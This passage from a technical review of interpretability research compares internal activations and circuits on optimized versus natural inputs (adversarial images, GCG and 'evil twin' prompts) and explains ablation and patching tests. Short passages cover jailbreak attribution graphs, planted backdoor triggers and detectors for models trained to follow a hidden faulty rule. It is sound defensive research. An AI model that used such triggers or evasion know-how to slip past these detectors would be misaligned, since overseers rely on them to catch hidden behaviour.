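where h gives the activations in that layer and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On a version of the layer test, the resulting images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. The paper calls them "supernatural images" and concludes that they activate units through the same circuits as natural images.

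The penalty accounts for much of this score. When λ was zero, the images drifted away from natural ones towards something like an ordinary visualization, even though they started from a photograph. The penalty worked best when applied to an early layer, so it did not directly constrain activations in later layers. But each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so an image that stays close to a photograph in an early layer will usually stay fairly close to it in later layers.

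An image can score higher than real photographs by being a good average of them, so a higher score is not necessarily stronger evidence. Suppose that a photograph's activations consist of a part shared by the whole class and an equally large part specific to that photograph, such as its background. Two photographs of the same class then have a correlation of 0.5. An image with only the shared part would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them, because only the photograph would have a specific part. If photographs of different classes had nothing in common, that image would score 1.41 on the layer test. VITAL's position in the middle of the clusters suggests that its images are averages of this kind.

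Imitating reference photographs also makes a visualization less informative about the target, because the image tends to show whatever the photographs contain. A visualization that only maximizes the target can reveal something nobody expected. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, so its output did not reflect the decline in quality.

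Weighting by relevance reduces this problem, but the researchers used unweighted activations for the output units, and the results in the table come from those. When they weighted the activations for agaric, a kind of mushroom, the image kept the cap but lost the stem, which has little to do with the network's decision. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people easily understand and images that are faithful to what the network uses.

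The layer test could still provide useful evidence if the search left some layers out. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce good images, so the blocks in between could be used for a test. If the activations there resembled those of photographs more than the matched blocks alone would predict, the images would have reproduced some of the network's normal processing that the search did not explicitly match. Researchers would still have to switch components off on both kinds of image to find out which components cause the target's activation.

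## Comparing activations on optimized and natural prompts

Researchers have also compared activations on optimized and natural text. Text has an advantage over images here because researchers can search for a prompt that makes the model write the same things as a natural prompt, so differences inside the model cannot simply reflect different outputs. An early comparison from 2023 did not match outputs this way, but one from 2025 did. Both found clear differences, though they give different impressions of how much those differences matter.

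### Three ways to ask for a fact

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested two small language models from Meta, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual recall. One task, for example, was to name the continent to which a place belongs. Each prompt consisted of a subject, such as Lavoisier Island, inserted into a template, and the templates were of three kinds:

- Human templates were ordinary phrases, such as "X belongs to the continent of Y".
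- Discrete machine-made templates were five tokens chosen by AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search and a forerunner of GCG. One of them read "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y".
- Continuous templates were five vectors that a method called OptiPrompt adjusted directly. They need not match any token in the vocabulary.

| Model | Template | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Human | 29.5% | 600 |
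| OPT-350m | Discrete | 43.4% | 40,900 |
| OPT-350m | Continuous | 54.9% | – |
| OPT-1.3b | Human | 28.8% | 400 |
| OPT-1.3b | Discrete | 46.1% | 30,300 |
| OPT-1.3b | Continuous | 58.0% | – |

The discrete templates were much more accurate than the human ones, although their perplexity was about 70 times as high. Perplexity has no straightforward definition for continuous templates because they contain no tokens.

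To compare what happens inside the models, Kervadec and colleagues looked at the units in the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. They counted a unit as activated by a template if its value was above zero for more than 20 per cent of the subjects. The overlap between two templates for the same task is then

overlap = 100 × (units that both activate) / (units that at least one activates).

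If two templates activate 300 units each and have 150 in common, their overlap is 150/450, or 33 on this scale. With 60 in common, it is 60/540, or 11.

Average overlap was between 33% and 66% for templates of the same kind, and between 13% and 26% for templates of different kinds. The lower range may be close to what chance would produce. Two templates that each activated a random fifth of the units would overlap by about 11%, or 25% if each activated two fifths. Overlap also falls when templates activate different numbers of units. If one template activates 200 units and another activates the same 200 plus 200 more, their overlap is only 50%.

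The machine-made templates often led to different answers, which may explain some of the difference in activations. Kervadec and colleagues checked whether pairs of templates that shared more units also led to the same answers more often. In OPT-350m, the correlation was 0.66 among human templates but 0.01 between human and discrete templates. In OPT-1.3b, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.13. So a discrete template that usually led to the same answers as a human one shared hardly more units with it than one that led to different answers. Either the model uses different units to answer the two kinds of template, or the units that determine the answer are too small a share of the total to affect the overlap.

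### The suggestion of a linguistic circuit

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural prompts recruit "a genuinely linguistic circuit". They base this on units typical of one kind of template. A unit counted as typical if it was among the 20 per cent that one kind activated most often and the 20 per cent that each of the other kinds activated least often. Its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the unit would affect the model's top prediction, also had to be in the top quarter. Of the nearly 100,000 feed-forward units in OPT-350m, 14 met these criteria for human templates, 4 for discrete ones and 58 for continuous ones.

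The researchers then ran the model on Wikipedia to find the tokens that activated these units most. The units typical of human templates responded to words such as "noticed", "really" and "these". Those typical of discrete templates often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename", and those typical of continuous templates often responded to punctuation and fragments of code. Looser selection thresholds gave similar results.

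This is weak evidence for a separate circuit. The selection excludes every unit that the kinds of template share, so it could not have revealed a shared mechanism for recalling the fact. Human templates also contain verbs and function words, which discrete templates mostly lack, so units that respond to such words will be typical of human templates regardless of how the model finds the answer. A large gradient shows that changing a unit would affect the prediction, but not that its current activity supports the right answer. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how units for punctuation help retrieve a fact.

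The difference may also shrink in larger models. Overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b, and the units typical of its discrete templates responded to more ordinary words. But this compares only two models, both tiny by current standards, with four such units in each.

### Prompts with matched outputs

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made the outputs similar before comparing activations. Their objective comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*. The model first writes n continuations, d₁ to dₙ, of a natural prompt p*. GCG then searches for a prompt p that minimizes

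D(p*‖p) = (1/n) Σ [ln P(dᵢ | p*) − ln P(dᵢ | p)].

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true divergence is zero only if each continuation has the same probability under both prompts.

The search stopped once the divergence reached 5, or after 500 steps, and the researchers kept prompts with a divergence of 10 or less. The outputs were therefore similar but not identical. At a divergence of 10, continuations are typically about 22,000 times less probable after the optimized prompt, but over a continuation of 30 tokens that is only a third of a nat per token.

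The experiment covered 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families. The researchers also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with whole words as tokens. For this model, the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." has an optimized twin that starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "waved glanced dancers."

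Melamed and colleagues could compare the tokens with the training text for two models. In both, optimized prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts did, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Normalized entropy, which is 0 if every token is the same and 1 if all tokens are equally common, was 0.90 for optimized prompts and 0.71 for natural ones in the story model, and 0.93 and 0.80 in Pythia-1.4B. Unusual tokens should produce unusual activations in at least the early layers, whatever mechanism later produces the output.

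The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. For each layer, they took the activations at the last token and computed the difference between the two averages in every dimension j:

Δⱼ = (average on natural prompts) − (average on optimized prompts).

They ranked the dimensions by this difference and gave the probe only the top few, and it was still highly accurate. Similar probes did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from other natural prompts or from randomly generated ones.

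### What a successful classifier shows

Kervadec and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the kinds of prompt and tested them on tasks absent from the training data. In every layer, accuracy was well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the classifiers ignored more than 99 per cent of the units. The difference is therefore consistent across subjects and doesn't depend on the wording of a particular task.

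But a classifier can work from a single reliable difference, which may have nothing to do with the target. In the earlier example of the invented unit T, 948 of the 1,000 units in the layer below had no connection to T. Suppose one of them detects unusual punctuation. A classifier could use it to pick out every optimized prompt, even if "for example" activates T in the normal way on all of them. A classifier could probably also separate English prompts from their French translations, but that alone wouldn't show that the model looks up the answer in two different ways.

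Surface differences like these do mislead classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a probe trained to separate AI-written from human text responded most strongly to punctuation. The final token could similarly mislead the probes in Melamed and colleagues' experiment, which read activations at that position, because some optimized prompts end in odd tokens such as "?).". The result for random prompts counts against this explanation, since those should often end in odd tokens too. The search may therefore leave a more specific trace, but whether that trace helps produce the output is unknown.

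A classifier's failure to distinguish optimized from natural prompts could be more informative than its success. If no classifier could distinguish them using the activations of everything that feeds the target, the target would be receiving much the same signals from both. The failure of a simple probe is weaker evidence, because the probe may miss differences that depend on combinations of units.

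### Divergence in the middle, convergence at the end

Melamed and colleagues also measured at which layer the model's predictions for the two prompts became similar. They took the last token's activations at every layer and passed them straight to the part of the model that normally turns the final layer's activations into next-token probabilities, which gave a provisional prediction for each layer. They then computed the KL divergence between the predictions for each natural prompt and its optimized twin.

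In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. In models without this training, the predictions tended to differ more in the early layers, but they also converged sharply at the end.

The late convergence, like the late rise in the layer test on images, is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the search selected prompts for similar outputs. Early similarity is also weak evidence because provisional predictions from early layers are often poor, and two poor predictions can resemble each other. The middle layers are more informative because the search did not constrain them directly.

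Even so, inputs that nobody optimized can show a similar pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) compared clean and corrupted photographs in a vision transformer. The two sets activated clearly different SAE latents in some middle layers but largely overlapping ones in the final layer. A model may simply need several layers to recover familiar content from an unfamiliar input.

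A better comparison would include other ways of producing the same output. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares a GCG suffix with two planted triggers, using only 16 examples in which all three led to answers of similar meaning. The two triggers' effects on the activations were more similar to each other than to the suffix's effect, especially in the middle and later layers.

### An ablation that damaged both kinds of prompt

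To find out whether optimized prompts depend on the dimensions that distinguish them, Melamed and colleagues set the top-ranked dimensions to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. This had a much larger effect than zeroing random dimensions. The effect was about equal for optimized and natural prompts in most layers, with exceptions in the first and last layers of some models. The researchers had expected a larger effect on optimized prompts, because earlier studies had found them more sensitive to token changes.

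Equal damage doesn't establish that the two kinds of prompt share a circuit, because the researchers chose these dimensions for having different averages on the two kinds. Suppose natural prompts produce the answer through dimension 1, which is inactive on optimized prompts, and optimized prompts produce it through dimension 2, which is inactive on natural ones. Both dimensions would rank near the top because their averages differ so much. Zeroing them together would destroy the answer for both kinds of prompt, even though the two routes have nothing in common.

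The ranking can also favour dimensions with large values on all prompts, because even a modest percentage difference in a large value is large in absolute terms. Zeroing such a dimension could disrupt the model's processing of almost any input. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to choose components for their effect on natural prompts, then remove them when running the model on optimized prompts.

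The ablation is evidence against the view that the distinguishing dimensions matter for optimized prompts but hardly at all for natural ones. The result is compatible with Kervadec and colleagues' finding of low overlap, because they examined individual feed-forward units, while this study examined the combined activations that pass from layer to layer. Neither study established which components both kinds of prompt engage.

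### Fillers, keywords and the last token

Optimized prompts look strange partly because some of their tokens have little effect on the output. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 optimized prompts for Pythia-6.9B. Each had ten tokens and produced exactly the same continuation as a much longer passage from Wikipedia. They removed tokens from each prompt one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73 per cent of the prompts, which lost an average of 2.6 tokens each.

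Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. Some were fillers, which had to be there but could be swapped for many unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Half of all tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer, but the average was about 303.

The last token mattered most, and removing or replacing it almost always changed the continuation. It also tended to fit the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, but the last token and the first token of the continuation formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary text. One optimized prompt contained the word "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark. The model continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing", just as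 it did after a natural sentence that introduced a quotation from a film critic.

Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one jumble, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". This is good evidence that the model was using the word's meaning, and it would be hard to explain if the prompt worked only as an arbitrary code. But such cases were uncommon, since only about 3 per cent of replacements changed a single word of the continuation.

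Natural prompts responded to the same edits in similar ways. On average, the researchers could remove 61 per cent of a natural prompt's tokens, and the last token was again the most important. Shuffling the tokens ruined both kinds of prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts exploit the way language models process text in general. Melamed and colleagues also found that the last token mattered most in the sentence about Tom and in its optimized twin, where removing the final full stop changed the model's output more than removing any other token.

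These experiments changed the text and measured the output, so they do not show which components produced that output, but they help explain the differences in activations. A filler produces its own activations, and any comparison of whole prompts will include them, even if the keywords and the last token determine the output in the usual way.

### Scrambled text that models understand

An optimized text can look like gibberish because it is a natural text with noise added. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for scrambled strings from which two language models could reconstruct an original passage. The search started with the passage's words in random order, mixed with some exclamation marks, then swapped tokens as GCG does. They then gave the resulting strings to other models as background for ordinary questions.

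Five models not used in the search answered 80 per cent of questions about invented facts correctly after reading the optimized text, compared with 98 per cent after reading the natural text and 54 per cent after reading the random starting text. On simple mathematics problems, the figures were 54, 88 and 27 per cent. The search had therefore added information that other models could use, though much less than the natural text contained.

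The tokens that also appeared in the original passage usually had the largest effect on the model's final activations. When the researchers stopped the search from using those tokens, performance became much worse. The models seem to detect familiar words and combine them based on how they fit together, which suggests that they use at least part of the normal mechanism. But this search started from natural words and rewarded strings that preserved their meaning. A search that rewards only the activation of a target does not specifically favor strings that engage the normal mechanism.

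Duan and colleagues also found that the model's representations of the scrambled and natural versions became more similar as it read the question. They interpret this as the model using the question to work out the correct word order. However, the question was the same in both cases, and reading identical words should make the activations more similar anyway. A control with an unrelated question would help separate the two effects.

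### Distance from natural activations

Researchers who want to detect unusual inputs often measure how far an input's activations are from the natural average. Plain distance can mislead, because some dimensions vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations, μ is their average on natural inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that dimension's standard deviation. A deviation of 1 then counts as 0.1 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 10, but as 10 in one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

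Estimating the covariance Σ takes many examples because a layer may have thousands of dimensions. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attacks while a model is generating text, therefore reduces the number of dimensions and then adjusts the estimated covariance to make it more stable.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such measures on models that reach their answers in two known ways. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned certain names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen prompt with a Bob-like name as more anomalous than one with an Alice-like name, so guessing would give 0.5.

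The Mahalanobis distance detector scored 0.82 on average for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied greatly between tasks. For Llama, the average over all detectors was above 0.9 on addition but only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned the faulty rule there too. Detection became harder in most tasks when the researchers used many names of each type instead of one, apparently because the detectors had been responding partly to the names themselves. Rare tokens in optimized prompts could distort a distance measure in the same way.

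### Active latents and reconstruction error

SAEs provide two more measures, the number of latents that an input activates and the error left when the SAE reconstructs the activations. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested both on a small model trained on children's stories that contained virtually no spelling mistakes. When they put a typing error in every word, the text activated nearly 30 per cent more latents in one of the middle layers. They combined the two measures in an "energy score":

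F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here x is the list of activations, Dz is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and s is the median error on the training text. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of latent i and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples that activate it. With natural logarithms, a latent active on 1 per cent of examples adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, while one active on half of them adds nothing. The score is therefore high when the SAE reconstructs the activations badly or uses latents that are rarely active on the training examples.

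The interference account predicts that shortcuts will activate many latents, and Gorton and Lewis observed more active latents in attacked images. But the experiment with typing errors shows that unfamiliar text can also activate more latents without being optimized. A more specific test would check whether the extra latents are weakly active, whether their directions overlap with the target's, and how much of the target's activation they supply.

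*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct, so researchers should compare reconstruction error on prompts of the same length. Autoencoders also sometimes reconstruct anomalies well, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) demonstrates, so a low error does not prove that an input is normal.

Two measures can succeed on the same tasks and still disagree about which texts are the most unusual, so a high correlation in one study and a low one in another need not conflict. Johnston and colleagues counted latents that had never been active on the trusted examples, and found that this detector's performance across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues compared the scores of individual texts, and found a correlation of less than 0.09 in either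 direction between their energy score and the Mahalanobis distance.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a measure that bears more directly on mechanism. For each attention head, they estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. Detectors based on these estimates performed worse overall than those based on activations. But in some cases where activation-based detectors did no better than chance, the estimated effects did modestly better, which suggests that they contain information about how the model reaches its answer that the distance between activations alone misses.

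## Testing the route by removing and swapping components

Researchers can test whether an optimized input takes the normal route by interfering with the network's components. This is more direct than comparing activations, which can't settle the question. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see whether the target's activation falls. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. If the target then responds, the copied activation was able to cause the response.

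The result depends on which components the researcher picks. They should be the ones that matter most on natural inputs. Melamed and colleagues instead ablated the ones that differ most between natural and optimized inputs. None of the studies cited here has run the full comparison, but several have run parts of it.

### A causal comparison step by step

1. Collect natural and optimized inputs that activate the target equally strongly. Optimized inputs often reach several times the natural activation, and a component that contributes 1 unit supplies all of an activation of 1 but only a third of an activation of 3. Stopping the search at the natural level avoids this problem.
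2. Split the natural inputs into two sets. On the first set, ablate each upstream component in turn and rank the components by how far the target's activation falls.
3. Ablate the top-ranked components together, on the second set of natural inputs and on the optimized inputs. The second set is needed because some components rank highly through peculiarities of the first, and will matter less on any new input, natural or optimized.
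4. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen components on both kinds of input. This measures how much damage any ablation of that size does.
5. Reverse the comparison. Rank components on some of the optimized inputs, then ablate the top ones on the remaining optimized inputs and on natural inputs.
6. Test sufficiency by patching. Take a neutral input that does not activate the target, give the top-ranked components the activations they have on a natural trigger, and measure how much of the target's activation appears. Then do the same with activations from an optimized input.

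Suppose that ablating the top 20 components removes 70 per cent of the target's activation on held-out natural inputs and 25 per cent on optimized ones. Ablating 20 random components removes 5 per cent on either kind. The scaled share is then

(25 − 5) / (70 − 5) ≈ 0.31.

Subtracting 5 removes the effect of general damage. Dividing by 65 adjusts for these components accounting for only part of the activation, even on natural inputs.

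A value near 1 would mean that optimized inputs depend on these components as much as natural inputs do, while a value near 0 would mean that the components matter no more to optimized inputs than random components do, as expected if optimized inputs use a shortcut. The value of 0.31 could mean that every optimized input depends partly on the normal components, or that about a third of the inputs depend on them fully and the rest not at all. Plotting the result for each input would distinguish these cases.

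The reversed comparison, which ranks components on optimized inputs, helps identify what supplies the rest. If the top components account for 65 per cent of the activation on other optimized inputs but only 6 per cent on natural ones, most of the optimized activation comes through components that natural inputs hardly use. If the second figure were 30 per cent, the optimized activation would be coming through a lesser part of the normal mechanism, such as the response to faint textures that helps a network recognize cats.

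Patching can reveal a normal route that ablation misses. If patching the top components' activations from an optimized input into a neutral input produces most of the target's activation, the normal route was active on the optimized input. A low score under ablation would then suggest that a second route was also active and could sustain the target on its own.

### Tracing paths through image classifiers

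*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to compare routes by tracing which connections contributed most to a classification. The method starts from the output unit for the predicted class, multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, and keeps the smallest set of products that supplies at least half of the unit's value. If the products are 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, the total is 10 and the method keeps the connections that supplied 4 and 3. It then repeats this for each unit those connections come from, layer by layer back to the image. The result is the image's "effective path".

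Qiu and colleagues combined the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class into a class path. They then measured what share of a new image's path lay inside the class path for its predicted class. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the share was almost always 1 for normal images and usually lower for adversarial ones. In AlexNet, a larger network, the share for adversarial images dropped most in the middle layers. Guessing would score 0.5 at detecting adversarial images, while a detector based on these overlaps scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on LeNet and mostly between 0.85 and 0.89 on two larger networks.

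So attacked images tend to reach a class along connections that the class's training images seldom use, which is consistent with a shortcut. But the detector also flagged about 94 per cent of randomly generated images on LeNet, so low overlap is not specific to optimization. The method also records which connections contributed most, not what would happen without them. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as soon as they deactivated parts of the path, but testing the route would require comparing the effect of deactivation on natural and attacked images of the same predicted class.

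Attribution graphs apply a similar idea to language models. Their nodes are features active on a particular prompt, and their edges estimate how much one feature influences another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.46 between the size of changes in the strongest paths and success at defeating safety training. This was measured over 30 pairs of prompts, with only four successes, and ablating the top three features stopped none of the four.

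### Patching attacked images

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu altered 256 photographs so that GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) assigned each to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then ran the network on each altered photograph with a single filter's activation replaced by its value on the original. They scored the effect from 0, if the replacement changed nothing, to 1, if it fully restored the original gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes.

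Rathi and Yu found that one filter stood out in each image. In the example they illustrate, that filter had an effect of 0.208, compared with an average of 0.002 across all filters. But 184 different filters stood out across the 256 images, and 87 did even when every attack targeted the same wrong class. They also searched for small circuits to patch. Most of these contained only two or three filters, and their average effect was 0.26, which leaves about three quarters of the change in the scores unexplained.

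Nearly all the standout filters were in the later layers, and Rathi and Yu infer that the network processes clean and attacked images alike until those layers. This inference is weak because a late filter feeds the output almost directly, while an early difference may be spread over so many filters that patching any one of them has little effect.

The experiment also leaves out the most important comparison for the route, between attacked images and natural images of the target class. If an attack makes the model classify a sombrero photograph as "magnetic compass", patching from the original photograph shows which filters carried the change. It doesn't show whether photographs of real compasses activate "magnetic compass" through the same filters. To find out, the researchers would have to rank filters on compass photographs and ablate the top ones on the attacked sombrero.

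### A circuit reused on changed prompts

Some experiments on language models test whether a circuit found on one kind of input also explains how the model handles another, though both kinds use natural wording. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had explained how the model gets this answer with a circuit that finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other.

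That method should fail if both names occur twice, as when "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives the drink. Yet GPT-2 ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89 per cent of the time. When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit on these prompts, they found the same 26 components as in the original. The circuit kept the original 110 connections and added 10 that carried information about the second "Mary". A third "Mary" required another 10 connections.

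A prompt that breaks the supposed rule can therefore still engage the same components, connected slightly differently. If an optimized prompt did the same, the result would count as an unusual combination of familiar components, not a shortcut.

### The closest thing to a full comparison

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, came closest to the full procedure, but they compared common words with rare ones instead of natural inputs with optimized ones. In their copying task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixture, and tested five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

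An algorithm called ACDC found the circuits by trying to remove each connection in turn. It replaces the connection's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, where random words replace the repeated sequence. If the model's output barely changes, the connection is left out of the circuit. Running this three times for each condition and model gave 75 circuits. On held-out prompts, every circuit beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

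In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37 per cent of their combined connections, about the same as two circuits from the same band (38 per cent). The connections that looked specific to one band were also useful on the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one band to the core that all conditions shared, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding random connections raised it by 1 point.

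The patching results were consistent with this. The researchers swapped the final token's activations between pairs of prompts, at the layer where swapping worked best. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94 per cent of the time, whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones.

A test that finds a shared mechanism is convincing only if it can also detect separate ones, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to recall the answer from a memorized table. Ablation confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent of their connections,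 compared with 79 per cent for circuits for the same rule.

The same design would work for optimized inputs, with natural triggers as one condition and optimized ones as the other, but it would need finer components. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not the features inside them. An optimized input that exploits interference could pass through the same block as a natural input but use different features within it, and testing whole blocks would make the mechanism look shared. Using SAE latents as the components would make that difference easier to detect.

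### Natural inputs that use several circuits

The scaled share can mislead when natural inputs have more than one main route to the target. The invented unit T has two, since either "for example" or "i.e." can activate it. Suppose that four fifths of the natural texts contain only "for example" and the rest only "i.e.", and that a researcher ablates only the top-ranked component, the detector for "for example". This removes 80 per cent of T's activation on average across the natural texts, but none from an optimized prompt that contains a plain "i.e.". The prompt's share is therefore 0, so it looks like a shortcut even though it uses a normal route.

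The remedy is to group the natural inputs by trigger and run the test within each group. Comparing the groups also provides a baseline for judging optimized prompts. If natural texts with "i.e." score 0 on components ranked using texts with "for example", the same score from an optimized prompt is not evidence that the prompt is abnormal.

The groups may be hard to identify in advance. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, including the one that picks the right name in the John and Mary prompts, on a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts each. It ablated everything outside each circuit and measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's. For the John and Mary circuit, the average KL divergence was 5.15, but the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved the gift of a kiss or a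 necklace. The paper suggests that this may be because components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones.

Even natural prompts built from one template may therefore engage components that don't show up in the average. An optimized input should be compared with the whole spread of natural results, since a search may well find an input as unusual as the one about giving a kiss. This comparison requires a fairly large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 96th percentile of 1,282 random inputs has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

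Repeated searches can find different circuits even when the inputs are alike. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits found for the same frequency band, yet a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. When several connections can do the same job, small accidents determine which ones the algorithm keeps. The list of top components for optimized inputs could therefore differ from the list for natural inputs for no important reason. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur helps. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

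### Components that compensate

Ablating a component can cause others to contribute more, as attention heads in a language model sometimes do when researchers ablate important heads. This is known as the Hydra effect. When it happens, the drop in the target's activation understates how much the target originally depended on the ablated component.

This distorts the comparison if it happens more on one kind of input. Suppose the top components supply 70 per cent of the activation on both natural and optimized inputs, but on optimized inputs a backup restores 45 points of the loss. Ablation then appears to remove only 25 per cent, as in the worked example, and the share is again 0.31, even though both kinds of input normally use the same route. A backup that responded mainly to natural inputs would have the opposite effect and could hide a shortcut.

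One remedy is to record all activations before the ablation and hold the other components at those values, so that they can't respond. This measures only the ablated component's direct contribution to the target, so a component that works through others will look unimportant. Another remedy is to find components whose contribution rises after the ablation and ablate those as well. If the optimized input's activation then collapses, those backup components were sustaining it.

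### Activations that ablation creates

Every ablation must replace the activation it removes with something else. Setting the activation to zero may create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Replacing it with its average over many inputs is usually less disruptive, but the resulting state may still not match any real input. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input. This is a value the component does produce, but it can carry information about that other input.

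Information imported from the corrupted prompt sometimes determines the circuit's output. One circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested predicts the next parameter in the description of a computer function. Seven of its ten worst failures used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter named "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt did not mention it.

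Ablation can also make a circuit look better than the model it came from. Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit for John and Mary on their changed prompts, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The numbers below measure each version's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the difference between the two names' log probabilities.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
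|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model becomes less certain as "Mary" recurs, because some of its heads suppress that name too. The original circuit has no connections for a repeated "Mary", since the prompts used to find it never repeated that name. The ablation therefore removes all information about the repetition, so the circuit suppresses only "John" and outputs "Mary" with more confidence than the full model. Nainani and colleagues call this a by-product of the evaluation. Adding the missing connections brought the circuit much closer to the model.

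The choice of replacement can also affect whether a small difference appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues' band-specific connections worked slightly better on their own band under resample ablation, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but not reliably under zero or mean ablation. They attribute the difference to the resampling. They may be right, but zero ablation reduced the three largest models to nearly chance performance, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

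Optimized inputs may be especially easy to disrupt because they already put the network in an unusual state, so the procedure measures the effect of random ablation separately on each kind of input. In the worked example, if random ablation removed 20 per cent of the activation on optimized inputs and still removed 5 per cent on natural ones, the share would be (25 − 20)/(70 − 5), or about 0.08. The result would look much more like a shortcut. Researchers should also repeat the test with more than one kind of replacement and distrust conclusions that depend on which one they use.

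### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A researcher may want to patch only the direction of a single feature and leave everything else in the layer alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the layer's activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that neither input uses. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x, and outputs 2H₂ + H₃. The output always equals x, which reaches it through H₃. H₁ changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and H₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

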